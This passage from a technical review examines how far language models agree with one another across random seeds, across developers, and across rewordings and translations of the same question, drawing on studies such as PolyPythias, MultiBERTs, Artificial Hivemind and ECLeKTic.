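Here *P*(*m*) and *Q*(*m*) are the total probabilities that the two models give to meaning *m*, and *p*ₘ and *q*ₘ are their distributions over the wordings of that meaning. The first sum is the divergence in content, and the second is the divergence in wording, weighted by how often the first model expresses each meaning.

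Suppose we ask a model what someone drives to work, and it answers "car" with probability 0.6, "automobile" with probability 0.3 and "bicycle" with probability 0.1. The table compares this model with three others.

| Other model: car, automobile, bicycle | Total divergence (nats) | From content | From wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.208 | 0 | 0.208 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0 |
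| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.781 | 0 | 0.781 |

The first and third models, like the original, give a car, under either name, a probability of 0.9. They differ only in which name is more likely. The second model, like the original, makes "car" twice as likely as "automobile", but it usually outputs "bicycle". Its total divergence is almost the same as the third model's, so the total cannot show whether two models differ in meaning or only in wording.

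Neither part of the total divergence can be negative, so the divergence in content is never larger than the total. If two models' distributions over complete answers are very close, their distributions over meanings must be close too. If the total divergence is large, their distributions over meanings may or may not be close.

Applying the split to real models requires complete answers, because an opening token such as "The" or "It" has no meaning on its own. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows that the total divergence for complete texts equals the sum of the next-token divergences, averaged over texts that the first model writes. The content part is harder to estimate, because a researcher would have to sample answers from both models, group all the answers by meaning and compare each model's share in each group. If the second model never produced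 a meaning that the first did, the estimated divergence would be infinite, so the researcher would need large samples or a measure with an upper limit.

*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) makes a related split, dividing the divergence between a grammar and a model among parts of the grammar. A literature search found no study that splits the divergence between models trained with different seeds into wording and content. The results of Fehlauer and colleagues therefore show that separately trained models assign different probabilities, especially to nouns and rare words, but not how often the models would give a reader different information.

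### Agreement on individual answers

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of wording. Van der Wal and colleagues tested their *PolyPythias* models on several, including ARC Easy and SciQ, which contain school-level science questions. They compared each run's answers with those of the seed 0 run, using Cohen's kappa to correct for chance agreement.

Agreement peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed near that level until the end of training. If the models choose each of the four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models trained on the same documents, but in a different order and from different starting weights, agree on 62.5% of the questions.

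Agreement between models does not necessarily mean that they know the answer. Agreement peaked early, at step 1,000, when the models had barely begun to beat random guessing, and dropped as their accuracy improved. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models agreed early on because all of them fell back on the same wrong answer.

The final level of agreement is also hard to interpret. A kappa of 0.5 could come from models that know largely the same facts and guess separately at the rest, or from models that often make the same mistakes. Distinguishing the two would require the rate of agreement on questions that both models got wrong. The models are tiny by current standards, and on some of the harder tests none beat random guessing, so much of their disagreement may come from facts that neither model had learned.

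Studies of BERT, an older type of language model, separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. Pretraining is the first round of training, on a large general corpus, and fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained 25 copies of BERT with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This let them compare two models with different pretraining seeds against a baseline of two that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

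On MNLI, a test of judging entailment between two sentences, pairs of models with the same pretraining agreed on 93.6% of the examples, and pairs with different pretraining agreed on 90.1%. The gap was wider on HANS, whose sentence pairs mislead models that judge entailment by shared words. On the HANS examples where the right answer was "no entailment", agreement was 88.3% with the same pretraining and 81.9% with different pretraining. Accuracy on these examples varied by almost 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed. The labelled examples in MNLI don't determine how a model should treat such misleading sentence pairs, so chance in pretraining had more influence on the results.

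Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, pretrained BERT models of five sizes from ten seeds each and fine-tuned every model five times. Two models of the same size with different pretraining seeds gave different labels to between 10.1% and 10.7% of the MNLI examples. Models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds differed on 7.2% to 8.6%. Overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points, because examples that one model got wrong and another got right were offset by examples where the reverse was true. The largest models disagreed slightly less than the smallest across pretraining seeds, but slightly more across fine-tuning seeds.

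### When only the fine-tuning seed changes

A much-cited kind of instability comes from fine-tuning alone, where every run starts from the same pretrained weights. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, open with a case in which two fine-tuned models are both 60% accurate but make the same prediction on only 20% of the examples.

This is almost certainly an illustration rather than a measurement. The figure doesn't specify a task, and the lowest agreement in the results is 67.6%. The 20% overlap is also exactly the minimum possible for two models with 60% accuracy.

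Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five random seeds on each of 13 tasks, then averaged the agreement over all ten pairs of seeds. The models agreed on 98.1% of examples in SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. They agreed on 67.6% in COPA, which asks the model to choose the more plausible cause or effect from two options.

The COPA result is worse than it sounds because the models' average accuracy was 73.2%, and with two options, models that made their errors independently would have agreed on about 60% of the questions. Changing the seed therefore removed most of the possible agreement beyond chance. Accuracy also had a standard deviation of nearly 13 percentage points across the five seeds, so some runs learned the task much less well than others. The low agreement reflects unstable fine-tuning at least as much as different interpretations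 of the questions. It is weak evidence about what the models learned from their original corpus, because they all came from a single training run on that corpus.

### Larger models and recalled facts

Researchers have also trained larger models from several seeds, but they mostly report total scores. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion weights on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. The models averaged 42.7% on TriviaQA and 16.4% on Natural Questions, two tests where a model has to produce a fact instead of choosing from a list. The standard deviations between seeds were only 0.45 and 0.60 percentage points.

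The ten models could produce those small deviations even if they knew different facts. If each model had an independent 42.7% chance of answering each of the 11,313 TriviaQA questions correctly, any two models would both be right or both be wrong on only 51% of the questions. Their total scores would still have a standard deviation of just 0.47 points, because luck averages out over so many questions. That is almost exactly the deviation Madaan and colleagues observed. Real models are surely more alike than this, since some questions are easier than others for every model. That similarity would lower the deviation, but differences in overall quality between seeds could raise it again.

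The same calculation is more informative for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage. If the models answered independently, their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.46 points, but the observed figure was 0.21. This smaller spread suggests that the models largely succeed and fail on the same passages.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, varied greatly across seeds on several tests. Accuracy still varied substantially when the data stayed the same and only the starting weights changed. HellaSwag was again among the steadier tests. Madaan and colleagues found more stable scores, perhaps because their models were larger and trained for longer, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

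There are few item-by-item results for larger models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared how models with 1 billion weights behaved on individual prompts. The corrected correlation was 0.81 between models with different pretraining seeds, and 0.985 between models that shared their pretraining and differed only in the seed of later training. In the BERT results, too, different pretraining reduced agreement more than different fine-tuning did.

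The research has a larger gap on recalled facts. A literature search found no study that measures how often models from different pretraining seeds give answers with the same meaning to the same open-ended factual questions. The closest results are counts of successes and failures. For example, *ufakzeka-1* (2026), which describes a Turkish model with 151 million weights, reports that three models trained on identical data with different seeds failed 3, 9 and 18 of the 50 trials in an identity test. These counts show that the seed affected how often the model failed, but not whether the models that failed gave the same wrong answer.

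The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could put short factual questions to several models that differ only in their pretraining seed, sample each model's answers more than once and compare agreement between models with the same-input baseline. When two models both answered a question wrongly, comparing their answers would show whether the shared corpus leads separate runs to the same error. The *PolyPythias* models are public but may have learned too few facts for a good test. The ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained would be better suited, but they were not public when van der Wal and colleagues surveyed such collections in 2025.

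## Do models from different developers agree because they share data?

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek probably train their models on much of the same text, because much of it comes from the public web. They rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't measure the overlap or train a comparison model without the shared text. Researchers can only compare the models' answers and try to infer the cause. The answers are often alike, and the models share many mistakes, but shared data is only one of several possible explanations.

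### Similar answers to open-ended requests

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a motto for a social media page or a metaphor about time. They sampled 50 responses to each request from each model at temperature 1 and compared the responses by embedding similarity.

For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's 50 responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from two different models to the same request had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, while responses to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the overlap was word for word, as when DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a range of phone cases.

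The team also pooled the 1,250 responses to each request and picked the 50 most similar to one another. On average, these came from about 8 models, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if each model had its own distinct answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources, or that some models may have learned from text that other models wrote, but did not test either idea.

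### A stricter baseline

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too weak a baseline for judging similarity. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they will be far more similar than answers to unrelated requests, such as a metaphor about time and an advertisement for a new religion.

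They obtained the responses of 43 of the original study's models and measured the similarity between answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.72 when a clustering program identified the different ideas and 0.70 when a language model labelled each response's main idea. The share of pairs above 0.8 was 32% with the first method and 20% with the second. A similarity of 0.8 therefore doesn't establish that two answers contain the same idea.

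Some of the effect remains after this comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of response pairs exceeded 0.8 in similarity even under a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is 1.9 or 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But those responses came from the same model, so the 61% is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they agree with one another. Average similarity between different models ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about the same as for answers with different ideas. Model pairs near the top of the range probably share ideas unusually often, though an average can't show how often.

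The stricter baseline may also remove too much. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated it from models' responses, so it includes any stylistic habits the models share when writing about the same topic.

If the models were indistinguishable, 50 responses drawn at random from the 1,250 would come from about 22 models. The observed figure of 8 models is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. Nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 human writers.

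Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. They plotted the responses in two dimensions and saw two clusters, one around "time is a river" and one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what time was compared to in 2,150 responses from 43 models, and found that 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. One idea dominated and many others were rare, which is more agreement than two clusters suggest. However, time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried on a newer set of models.

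The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may reflect what people write. Testing this would require people's responses to the same requests, which neither team has. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Shared wrong answers

Shared errors are better evidence of a common cause than shared right answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM and one run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

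| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement if wrong options were chosen at random | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to look for features that predict agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more. Both effects are small compared with the 40% agreement that the regression predicts for two models of average size and accuracy that share neither. The architecture effect may partly reflect shared data, since many models on that leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of other models and inherit what those models learned in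 pretraining.

More accurate models shared more errors. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than two average models. Models may become more alike as they improve, including in their mistakes. But the questions that good models still get wrong may also be unusual. Some may have an especially plausible wrong option. Others may have an error in the answer key, in which case two models that both give the right answer would be counted as sharing a mistake.

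Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, stand out because they chose the same option on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Overlapping web text seems unlikely to explain the match, since the *PolyPythias* runs reached a kappa of only about 0.5 after training on identical documents. The PolyPythias models were tiny, so the comparison is rough, but errors this similar suggest a closer link, such as a common base model.

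### Letter preferences and tempting options

Models can also share errors because of the format of the test. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models 500 four-option questions and looked for groups of questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together. Each model answered every question four times, with the correct option under a different letter each time. The strongest pattern that remained after allowing for overall skill followed the letter of the correct answer and had little to do with the question's content.

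This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time when the options were in their original order. The pattern was smaller without that model. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the correct answer under each of the four letters, the remaining excess was barely significant, and removing one model from each of two near-duplicate pairs eliminated it.

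Ali's test records only whether answers are right, so it doesn't measure how often models choose the same wrong option. A shared preference for one letter would also make that happen more often. Suppose two models know none of the answers, and each chooses A 70% of the time and B, C and D 10% of the time each. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, the models will agree on 62% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 33% for random guessing. Letter preference probably doesn't explain most of the agreement Kim and colleagues found, because agreement was higher among accurate models, which need to guess less often. Rotating the options would show how much it contributes.

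Tempting wrong options are harder to correct for. Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to do so in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which compared 38 models on ten tests. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. The pairs still agreed more than expected, averaging roughly 0.14 on a scale where 0 is the expected agreement and 1 is the maximum.

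This excess could overstate or understate what a pair shares. The expected rate assumes that two models fail independently, but some questions are hard for every model. If two models each fail half the questions independently, both will fail a third of the questions that at least one fails. If they fail exactly the same half because those questions are harder, both will fail all of them, and the measure will show an excess even if they choose their wrong options independently. The excess could be too low if shared data drew all 38 models to the same wrong option, because the correction would treat that option as tempting and remove the effect of the shared data.

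### Different choices of subject

The similarities appear weaker when models can choose what to write about. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 each write an encyclopedia from memory. Each model started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, added links to related subjects, wrote articles on those, and so on. Among the first 120,000 or so articles from each model, only 20,417 subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias, or 7.3% of all distinct subjects.

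The 7.3% is a share of the combined list. The subjects in common make up about 17% of a single encyclopedia. The method also magnifies small differences, because an early choice of links affects which subjects the model reaches later. But overlap was low even when the researchers limited the models to one topic. Two models typically shared 17% to 22% of their combined subjects on Ancient Babylon, the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia.

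Saeed and Razniewski interpret the low overlap as a real difference in the models' knowledge. They cite earlier work in which repeated runs of one model differed much less than runs of different models. That supports a difference between the models, but it may be in the subjects their output covers rather than in their knowledge. A model could still have good knowledge of a subject missing from the first 120,000 articles.

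Models can have low overlap without contradicting each other. In a sample of the common subjects, Wikipedia supported at least 95% of the claims from each model that it could either confirm or refute, so few of these claims could contradict those of another model.

These results are compatible with the dominance of the river metaphor, because a request for one metaphor gets a model's first choice, while writing an encyclopedia of 120,000 articles requires going far beyond the most obvious subjects. Wikipedia had articles on 94% of the sampled subjects that all three models chose, but on only 71% or 72% of a separate sample from each model, so the shared subjects tend to be better known. The predictions of models that differ only in seed also agree more closely for common tokens than for rare ones.

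### Other explanations for agreement

**Similar post-training.** After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to behave as an assistant, starting with example answers to instructions. Aiming for the same helpful style could make their models alike. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that answers had already converged in meaning after this first stage. But they also produced similar convergence in models without any post-training, just by changing the prompt. In their controlled experiments, training on example answers could reveal or strengthen convergence but not introduce it. This is evidence against post-training as the only cause, but it doesn't show that shared data is responsible. The researchers suggest that convergence may arise from the training objective itself.

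A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its phrases and errors without being trained on any of its original corpus. This may also happen by accident, when a developer collects model-written text from the web. These answers are a kind of shared data, but they would make the two models alike even if the human writing each learned from were entirely different.

Most language models use some version of the transformer, a design that may favour certain answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* links architecture to agreement, but models also become alike in some respects without sharing a corpus. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares five independently developed models, each trained mainly on a different language (English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish or Italian). Their internal representations of matching sentences had similarities between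 0.61 and 0.84, against an average of 0.18 for mismatched sentences. However, models with similar representations may still give different answers, and the similarity may arise because texts in all five languages describe the same world.

Models may also agree because a prompt has one obvious answer, and this explanation is the hardest to separate from shared data. If people usually compare time to a river, two models trained on completely different samples of English writing will both learn to do so, and their agreement would reflect a shared culture.

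Measuring how often people agree would help to test this, and there is some evidence from other tasks. Kim and colleagues report that Wenger and Kenett (2025) found models' responses on creative tasks to be much more similar to each other than people's were. Models could be this similar without sharing documents, because they may exaggerate a preference that is common among people. Suppose 40% of people choose the river and everyone else chooses something unique. Two people would then agree 16% of the time, while two models that had learned this preference and each chose the river 90% of the time would agree at least 81% of the time.

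### How could researchers separate these explanations?

The most direct method would be to train pairs of models from scratch, changing one thing at a time. Researchers would ask each pair the same questions and compare its agreement with that of two models that differ only in random seed.

| Difference between the two models | What a fall in agreement would measure |
|---|---|
| Separate sets of documents from the same source | The effect of sharing particular documents |
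| Documents from different sources, such as books and web pages | The effect of sharing a source |
| Different architectures | The effect of sharing a design |
| Different post-training examples | The effect of similar post-training |
| Text from a different outside model added to each corpus | The effect of copying the same model |

Each comparison would need several seeds. The corpora should contain no model-written text except what the researcher adds. Multiple-choice options should rotate among the letters so that a preference for one letter doesn't favor one answer.

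The researcher could avoid obvious answers by inventing facts, as Gaber and colleagues did for their bilingual experiments. For example, some documents might state that a fictional company was founded in 1931. If both models are trained on those documents and give that date, while models trained without them don't, the documents must be the cause. To test whether real shared errors arise in the same way, the researcher could add a common misconception to one corpus, both or neither, and count how often the two models repeat it.

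This would be expensive, since the models must be large enough to remember facts, and the results might not hold for much larger commercial models. It would be cheaper to take existing models whose training corpora are public and search those corpora for the source of each wrong answer that two models share. Finding the source in both corpora would make shared data a more plausible explanation, but the wrong answer might be plausible enough that both models would have given it anyway.

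## Does one model give the same answer when the question is reworded or translated?

When two separately trained models disagree, the cause may be their training data, design or random seed. Asking one model the same question in two wordings removes these differences, so any disagreement beyond what repeating the same wording produces comes from the change in wording. Larger models usually give more consistent answers when a question is paraphrased. Size has helped less when the question is translated, particularly into a language with a different script.

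Much of this work goes back to ParaRel, a hand-made collection of 328 paraphrases covering 38 kinds of fact, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as showing poor consistency that varied widely between kinds of fact.

### GPT-3.5 and its own paraphrases

Ohmer and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so their results are dated, but their method is still a good template for such experiments. GPT-3.5 paraphrased each question in English or translated it into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish, then answered both the original and the new version. The researchers had the model write the new versions itself because they wanted pairs that the model, and not just a human reader, would treat as equivalent. They also ran the original English questions twice to measure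 how consistent the answers were when the input didn't change. Finally, they compared each consistency score with the highest score possible given the model's accuracy on the two versions. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in one version and 60% in the other, its answers can match on at most 80% of the questions.

One set of 117 questions asked who won a particular medal in the men's or women's downhill at a particular Winter Olympics. GPT-3.5's accuracy was below 38% in every version of the questions. It gave the same answer 88.9% of the time when it received the same English question twice, but only 61.5% of the time when it received a paraphrase. The margin of error with 117 questions is about 9 percentage points, so the drop is too large to be an accident of sampling. In almost all the inconsistent cases, the model named a different athlete, usually the winner of another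 medal in the same event or the winner of another competition.

GPT-3.5's answers changed with the wording, but the high baseline shows that it had a fairly stable answer to each wording, often a wrong one. If it had guessed evenly among many skiers whenever it didn't know the answer, two runs would have agreed on little more than the questions it got right, which were fewer than 38%.

The lowest consistency in the study, 51.2%, was on the German version of XNLI, a test where the model must say whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy on XNLI varied by at most 12.7 points between versions, so the highest possible consistency was at least 87%.

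This result is weaker evidence about German than it seems, because most of the inconsistency came from the model's response to a single text, the only German instruction tested. Each XNLI prompt contains a long instruction and a pair of sentences, and the researchers also translated one part at a time. With German sentences and the English instruction, GPT-3.5 gave the same label as before in 88.5% of cases. With the German instruction and English sentences, it did so in only 57.9%. The figure was only slightly higher for a paraphrased English instruction, at 64.0%, but it reached 82.4% for the Swedish instruction, even though Swedish makes up a much smaller share of the web than German.

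Poor translations seem to explain few of the inconsistencies. Native speakers judged the translated instructions largely correct. Keeping only the sentence pairs with the best translation scores changed consistency by less than 3 points in either direction. When Ohmer and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's translations of the test sentences with the published ones, consistency fell in six of seven cases. Arithmetic written in words, such as "three hundred seventy-five plus twenty-three", was a partial exception, because the model mistranslated the numbers in 19% of the Swedish questions.

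### Are larger and newer models steadier?

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) compared ten models on multiple-choice questions in three wordings: the original, a paraphrase by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and another by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each wording was presented with the options in eight different orders, so each model answered every question 24 times. For each question, Choi calculated the model's accuracy on each wording over the eight orders, then took the standard deviation of the three accuracies. The model's score, called XParaCon, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation over all questions. A higher score means the model's accuracy varied less between wordings, but the size of the score is hard to interpret.

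The table therefore shows the scores converted back to standard deviations. For comparison, a model that answered correctly in all eight orders for two wordings and in four of the eight for the third would have a standard deviation of 24 points.

| Model | Accuracy, general knowledge | Variation between wordings (points) | Accuracy, maths | Variation between wordings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
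| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 22 | 74% | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 11 | 86% | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88% | 10 | 93% | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 16 | 34% | 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 86% | 11 | 90% | 9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80% | 14 | 94% | 4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 87% | 11 | 94% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 10 | 92% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 86% | 10 | 94% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 9 | 96% | 3 |

The number after each open model's name is its size in billions of weights. Within each family, the larger model varied less on general knowledge. But on maths, the small Qwen3 model varied less than the one with 30 billion weights.

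Choi's selection of questions exaggerates some of these differences. He kept only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in all eight orders for one or two of the wordings, but not for all three. That model was therefore bound to look inconsistent, which explains part of the large gap between it and the larger Llama models. The gaps within the Mistral and Qwen3 families are much smaller, and they are better evidence because those models were not used to select the questions. A typical exam question would probably produce less variation, since the selected questions are unusually sensitive to wording.

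The measure also compares accuracy instead of answers, so a model that gives three different wrong answers to three wordings of a question counts as perfectly steady. On maths, Mistral 7B looks steadier than Llama 3.1 8B, but it got only about a third of the questions right, and its wrong answers may have varied widely between wordings. A model with 96% accuracy has little room to vary, so much of the advantage of large models may come from answering more questions correctly.

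The comparison offers little evidence that newer models are more consistent than older ones of similar accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, varied least, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both from 2025. But it had written one of the three wordings, and its own phrasing may be easier for a model to follow. If consistency improves with accuracy, the stronger models released since then should vary less on these questions, but that wouldn't show how they behave on questions that are hard for them.

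Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran a broader study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, using ordinary test questions without selecting those sensitive to wording. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six well-known tests, then gave them to 34 models. The models scored significantly lower on the paraphrases, but their ranking stayed fairly stable.

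The stable ranking offers limited reassurance because the models' average accuracy ranged from 24%, no better than guessing among four options, to 87%. With gaps that wide, the order could hold even if rewording changed the scores considerably. The drop in scores also has more than one possible cause. The tests date from 2017 to 2020, so the models may have met the original wording in training. Some paraphrases may also have damaged the questions. HellaSwag's passages, for example, are deliberately unfinished, but the paraphrasing prompt told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment in a natural way. A completed passage may fit none of the four endings. Lunardi and colleagues validated their paraphrases, but a fall in accuracy on such items would still be weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording than a fall on plain questions.

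In medicine, a small change in wording can completely change the meaning, yet "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can have very similar embeddings. Alkaeed and colleagues therefore used bidirectional entailment to check the questions instead of the answers. They generated ten rewordings of each of 200 medical exam questions and kept only those that passed. A language model then judged the remaining rewordings, and a clinician audited them.

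One study compared 16 open models, some general-purpose and some with extra medical training. The medical training didn't reliably make a model more consistent. Several medical models were among the most consistent, but so were some general ones, and the effect differed from model to model. Changes in a model's confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answer, so a doctor could not safely use its stated certainty to tell which diagnoses would stay the same if the question were reworded.

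Very small models are probably much less consistent. Flouro and Chadwick report that Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, gave its most common answer to only 24% of a question's paraphrases on average. This figure is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 30% for arithmetic and 44% for facts, and because differences in answer format account for some of the disagreement. Even the highest of these values is low, but it comes from 50 questions.

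### Comparing rankings across languages

Comparing answers across languages is harder because a model may be much less accurate in one language than in another. If researchers count only matching answers that are correct, the model will look inconsistent in any language where it knows little. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) introduces the RankC score, designed to avoid this problem. RankC compares how a model ranks a list of candidate answers in two languages, whether or not the top candidate is right.

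For a question with *N* candidates, the score is

RankC = Σ *w*ⱼ *P*@*j*

where *P*@*j* is the fraction of the top *j* candidates that the two languages have in common. The weights *w*ⱼ are proportional to *e*^(*N* − *j*) and add up to 1, so the top of the ranking counts most. The scores for single questions are then averaged.

Suppose a model, asked in English for the capital of Morocco, ranks three candidates in the order Rabat, Marrakesh, Casablanca. The weights are 0.67 for the top candidate, 0.24 for the top two and 0.09 for all three.

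| Ranking in the other language | *P*@1 | *P*@2 | *P*@3 | RankC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabat, Marrakesh, Casablanca | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Rabat, Casablanca, Marrakesh | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Marrakesh, Rabat, Casablanca | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Casablanca, Marrakesh, Rabat | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 |

The last row shows that RankC never reaches zero, because both lists always contain the same candidates. Two random rankings of ten candidates would score 0.16 on average, and two random rankings of four would score 0.38. Scores from tests with different numbers of candidates are therefore not comparable.

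Qi and colleagues applied the score to 6,792 questions in 17 languages, with about ten candidates each. The average over all pairs of languages was low in all three models they examined in detail. It was lowest in BLOOM-3b, a multilingual model with 3 billion weights, which scored 25%, only about 9 points above random ranking. Some candidates are plainly of the wrong kind, such as "Germany" as Steve Jobs's employer, so a model could beat random ranking by placing companies above other candidates, without using any facts about Jobs.

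Making the model larger improved accuracy but barely improved consistency. Between the smallest BLOOM model, with 0.56 billion weights, and BLOOM-3b, average accuracy rose from 21% to 26%, while RankC rose by about 2 points.

The best predictor of a language pair's RankC score was the share of subwords, the word fragments in the model's vocabulary, that the two languages had in common. On a larger set of 53 languages, this overlap had a correlation with RankC of about 0.7 in all three models. The correlation was between 0.28 and 0.40 for how closely the languages were related, and between 0.14 and 0.22 for how similar their grammar was.

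Some of this correlation could come from the test, because the names in the questions and answers are often spelled alike in several languages. But when Qi and colleagues measured the overlap on a separate collection of translated sentences, the correlation was still above 0.6. They also found that consistency can fail even between closely related languages. Russian and Ukrainian had the highest score of any pair in BLOOM-3b, but when asked where the British politician David Cameron worked, the model answered "London" in Russian and "Moscow" in Ukrainian. The two versions of that question had few subwords in common.

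A correlation can't establish that shared subwords cause the agreement, because languages that share many subwords also tend to share a script and borrowed words, and often news and history. But the finding does predict that models should have the most trouble between languages with different scripts, and later tests on much stronger models support this.

### Questions about local knowledge

A model may answer a question about Paris consistently in 12 languages because its training text contained the answer in all 12. To make this unlikely, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt's voice in German films. They generated questions from these articles, had people check them, and translated them into the other 11 languages, which produced 384 questions,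 each in 12 languages.

Two scores describe the results. The overall score is the share of cases where the model answers correctly in both the source language (the one the article exists in) and the language of the question. The transfer score is the same share, counted only among questions the model answers correctly in the source language. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives the model's accuracy in the source language.

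| Model | Right in the source language | Transfer score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 67.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 60.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 23.5% | 2.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

When the best models of early 2025 knew an answer in its source language, they failed to give it in another language about a third of the time. The failure rate is probably slightly higher than in the table, because the average seems to include the source language, where the transfer score is 100% by definition. Leaving it out would lower Gemini 2.0 Pro's score to about 62%.

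Some of these failures may occur even without a change of language, because the facts are obscure and a model that gets one right may get it wrong when asked again in the same words. The test doesn't measure how often this happens, since it automatically scores the source language at 100% rather than asking the same question again. The transfer score also ignores matching wrong answers, so it measures consistency only partly.

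Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to about 72 billion weights. The overall score kept rising with size, but the transfer score rose quickly only up to 14 billion weights. A further fivefold increase in size added about 7 points. The largest models did better mainly because they knew more facts in the source language.

Gemini 2.0 Flash could read a text in one language and answer in another, but without the text it often failed to recall the fact. It answered 94.3% correctly when the prompt included the relevant text in the source language, while its overall score with no hint was 34.5%. Telling it that it could use its knowledge from other languages made almost no difference. Naming the source language raised the score to 41.4%, and giving the title of the article in that language raised it to 47.4%. Goldman and colleagues had no control over the training text,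 so they could only assume that facts missing from a language's Wikipedia were rare in that language's training data.

Transfer was much easier between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every fact it could recall in German to Indonesian, though there were at most 16 of them. It transferred only 23.5% of the facts it could recall in Portuguese to Japanese. Indonesian isn't related to German or Portuguese, but all three use the Latin alphabet.

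### Is the barrier the language or the script?

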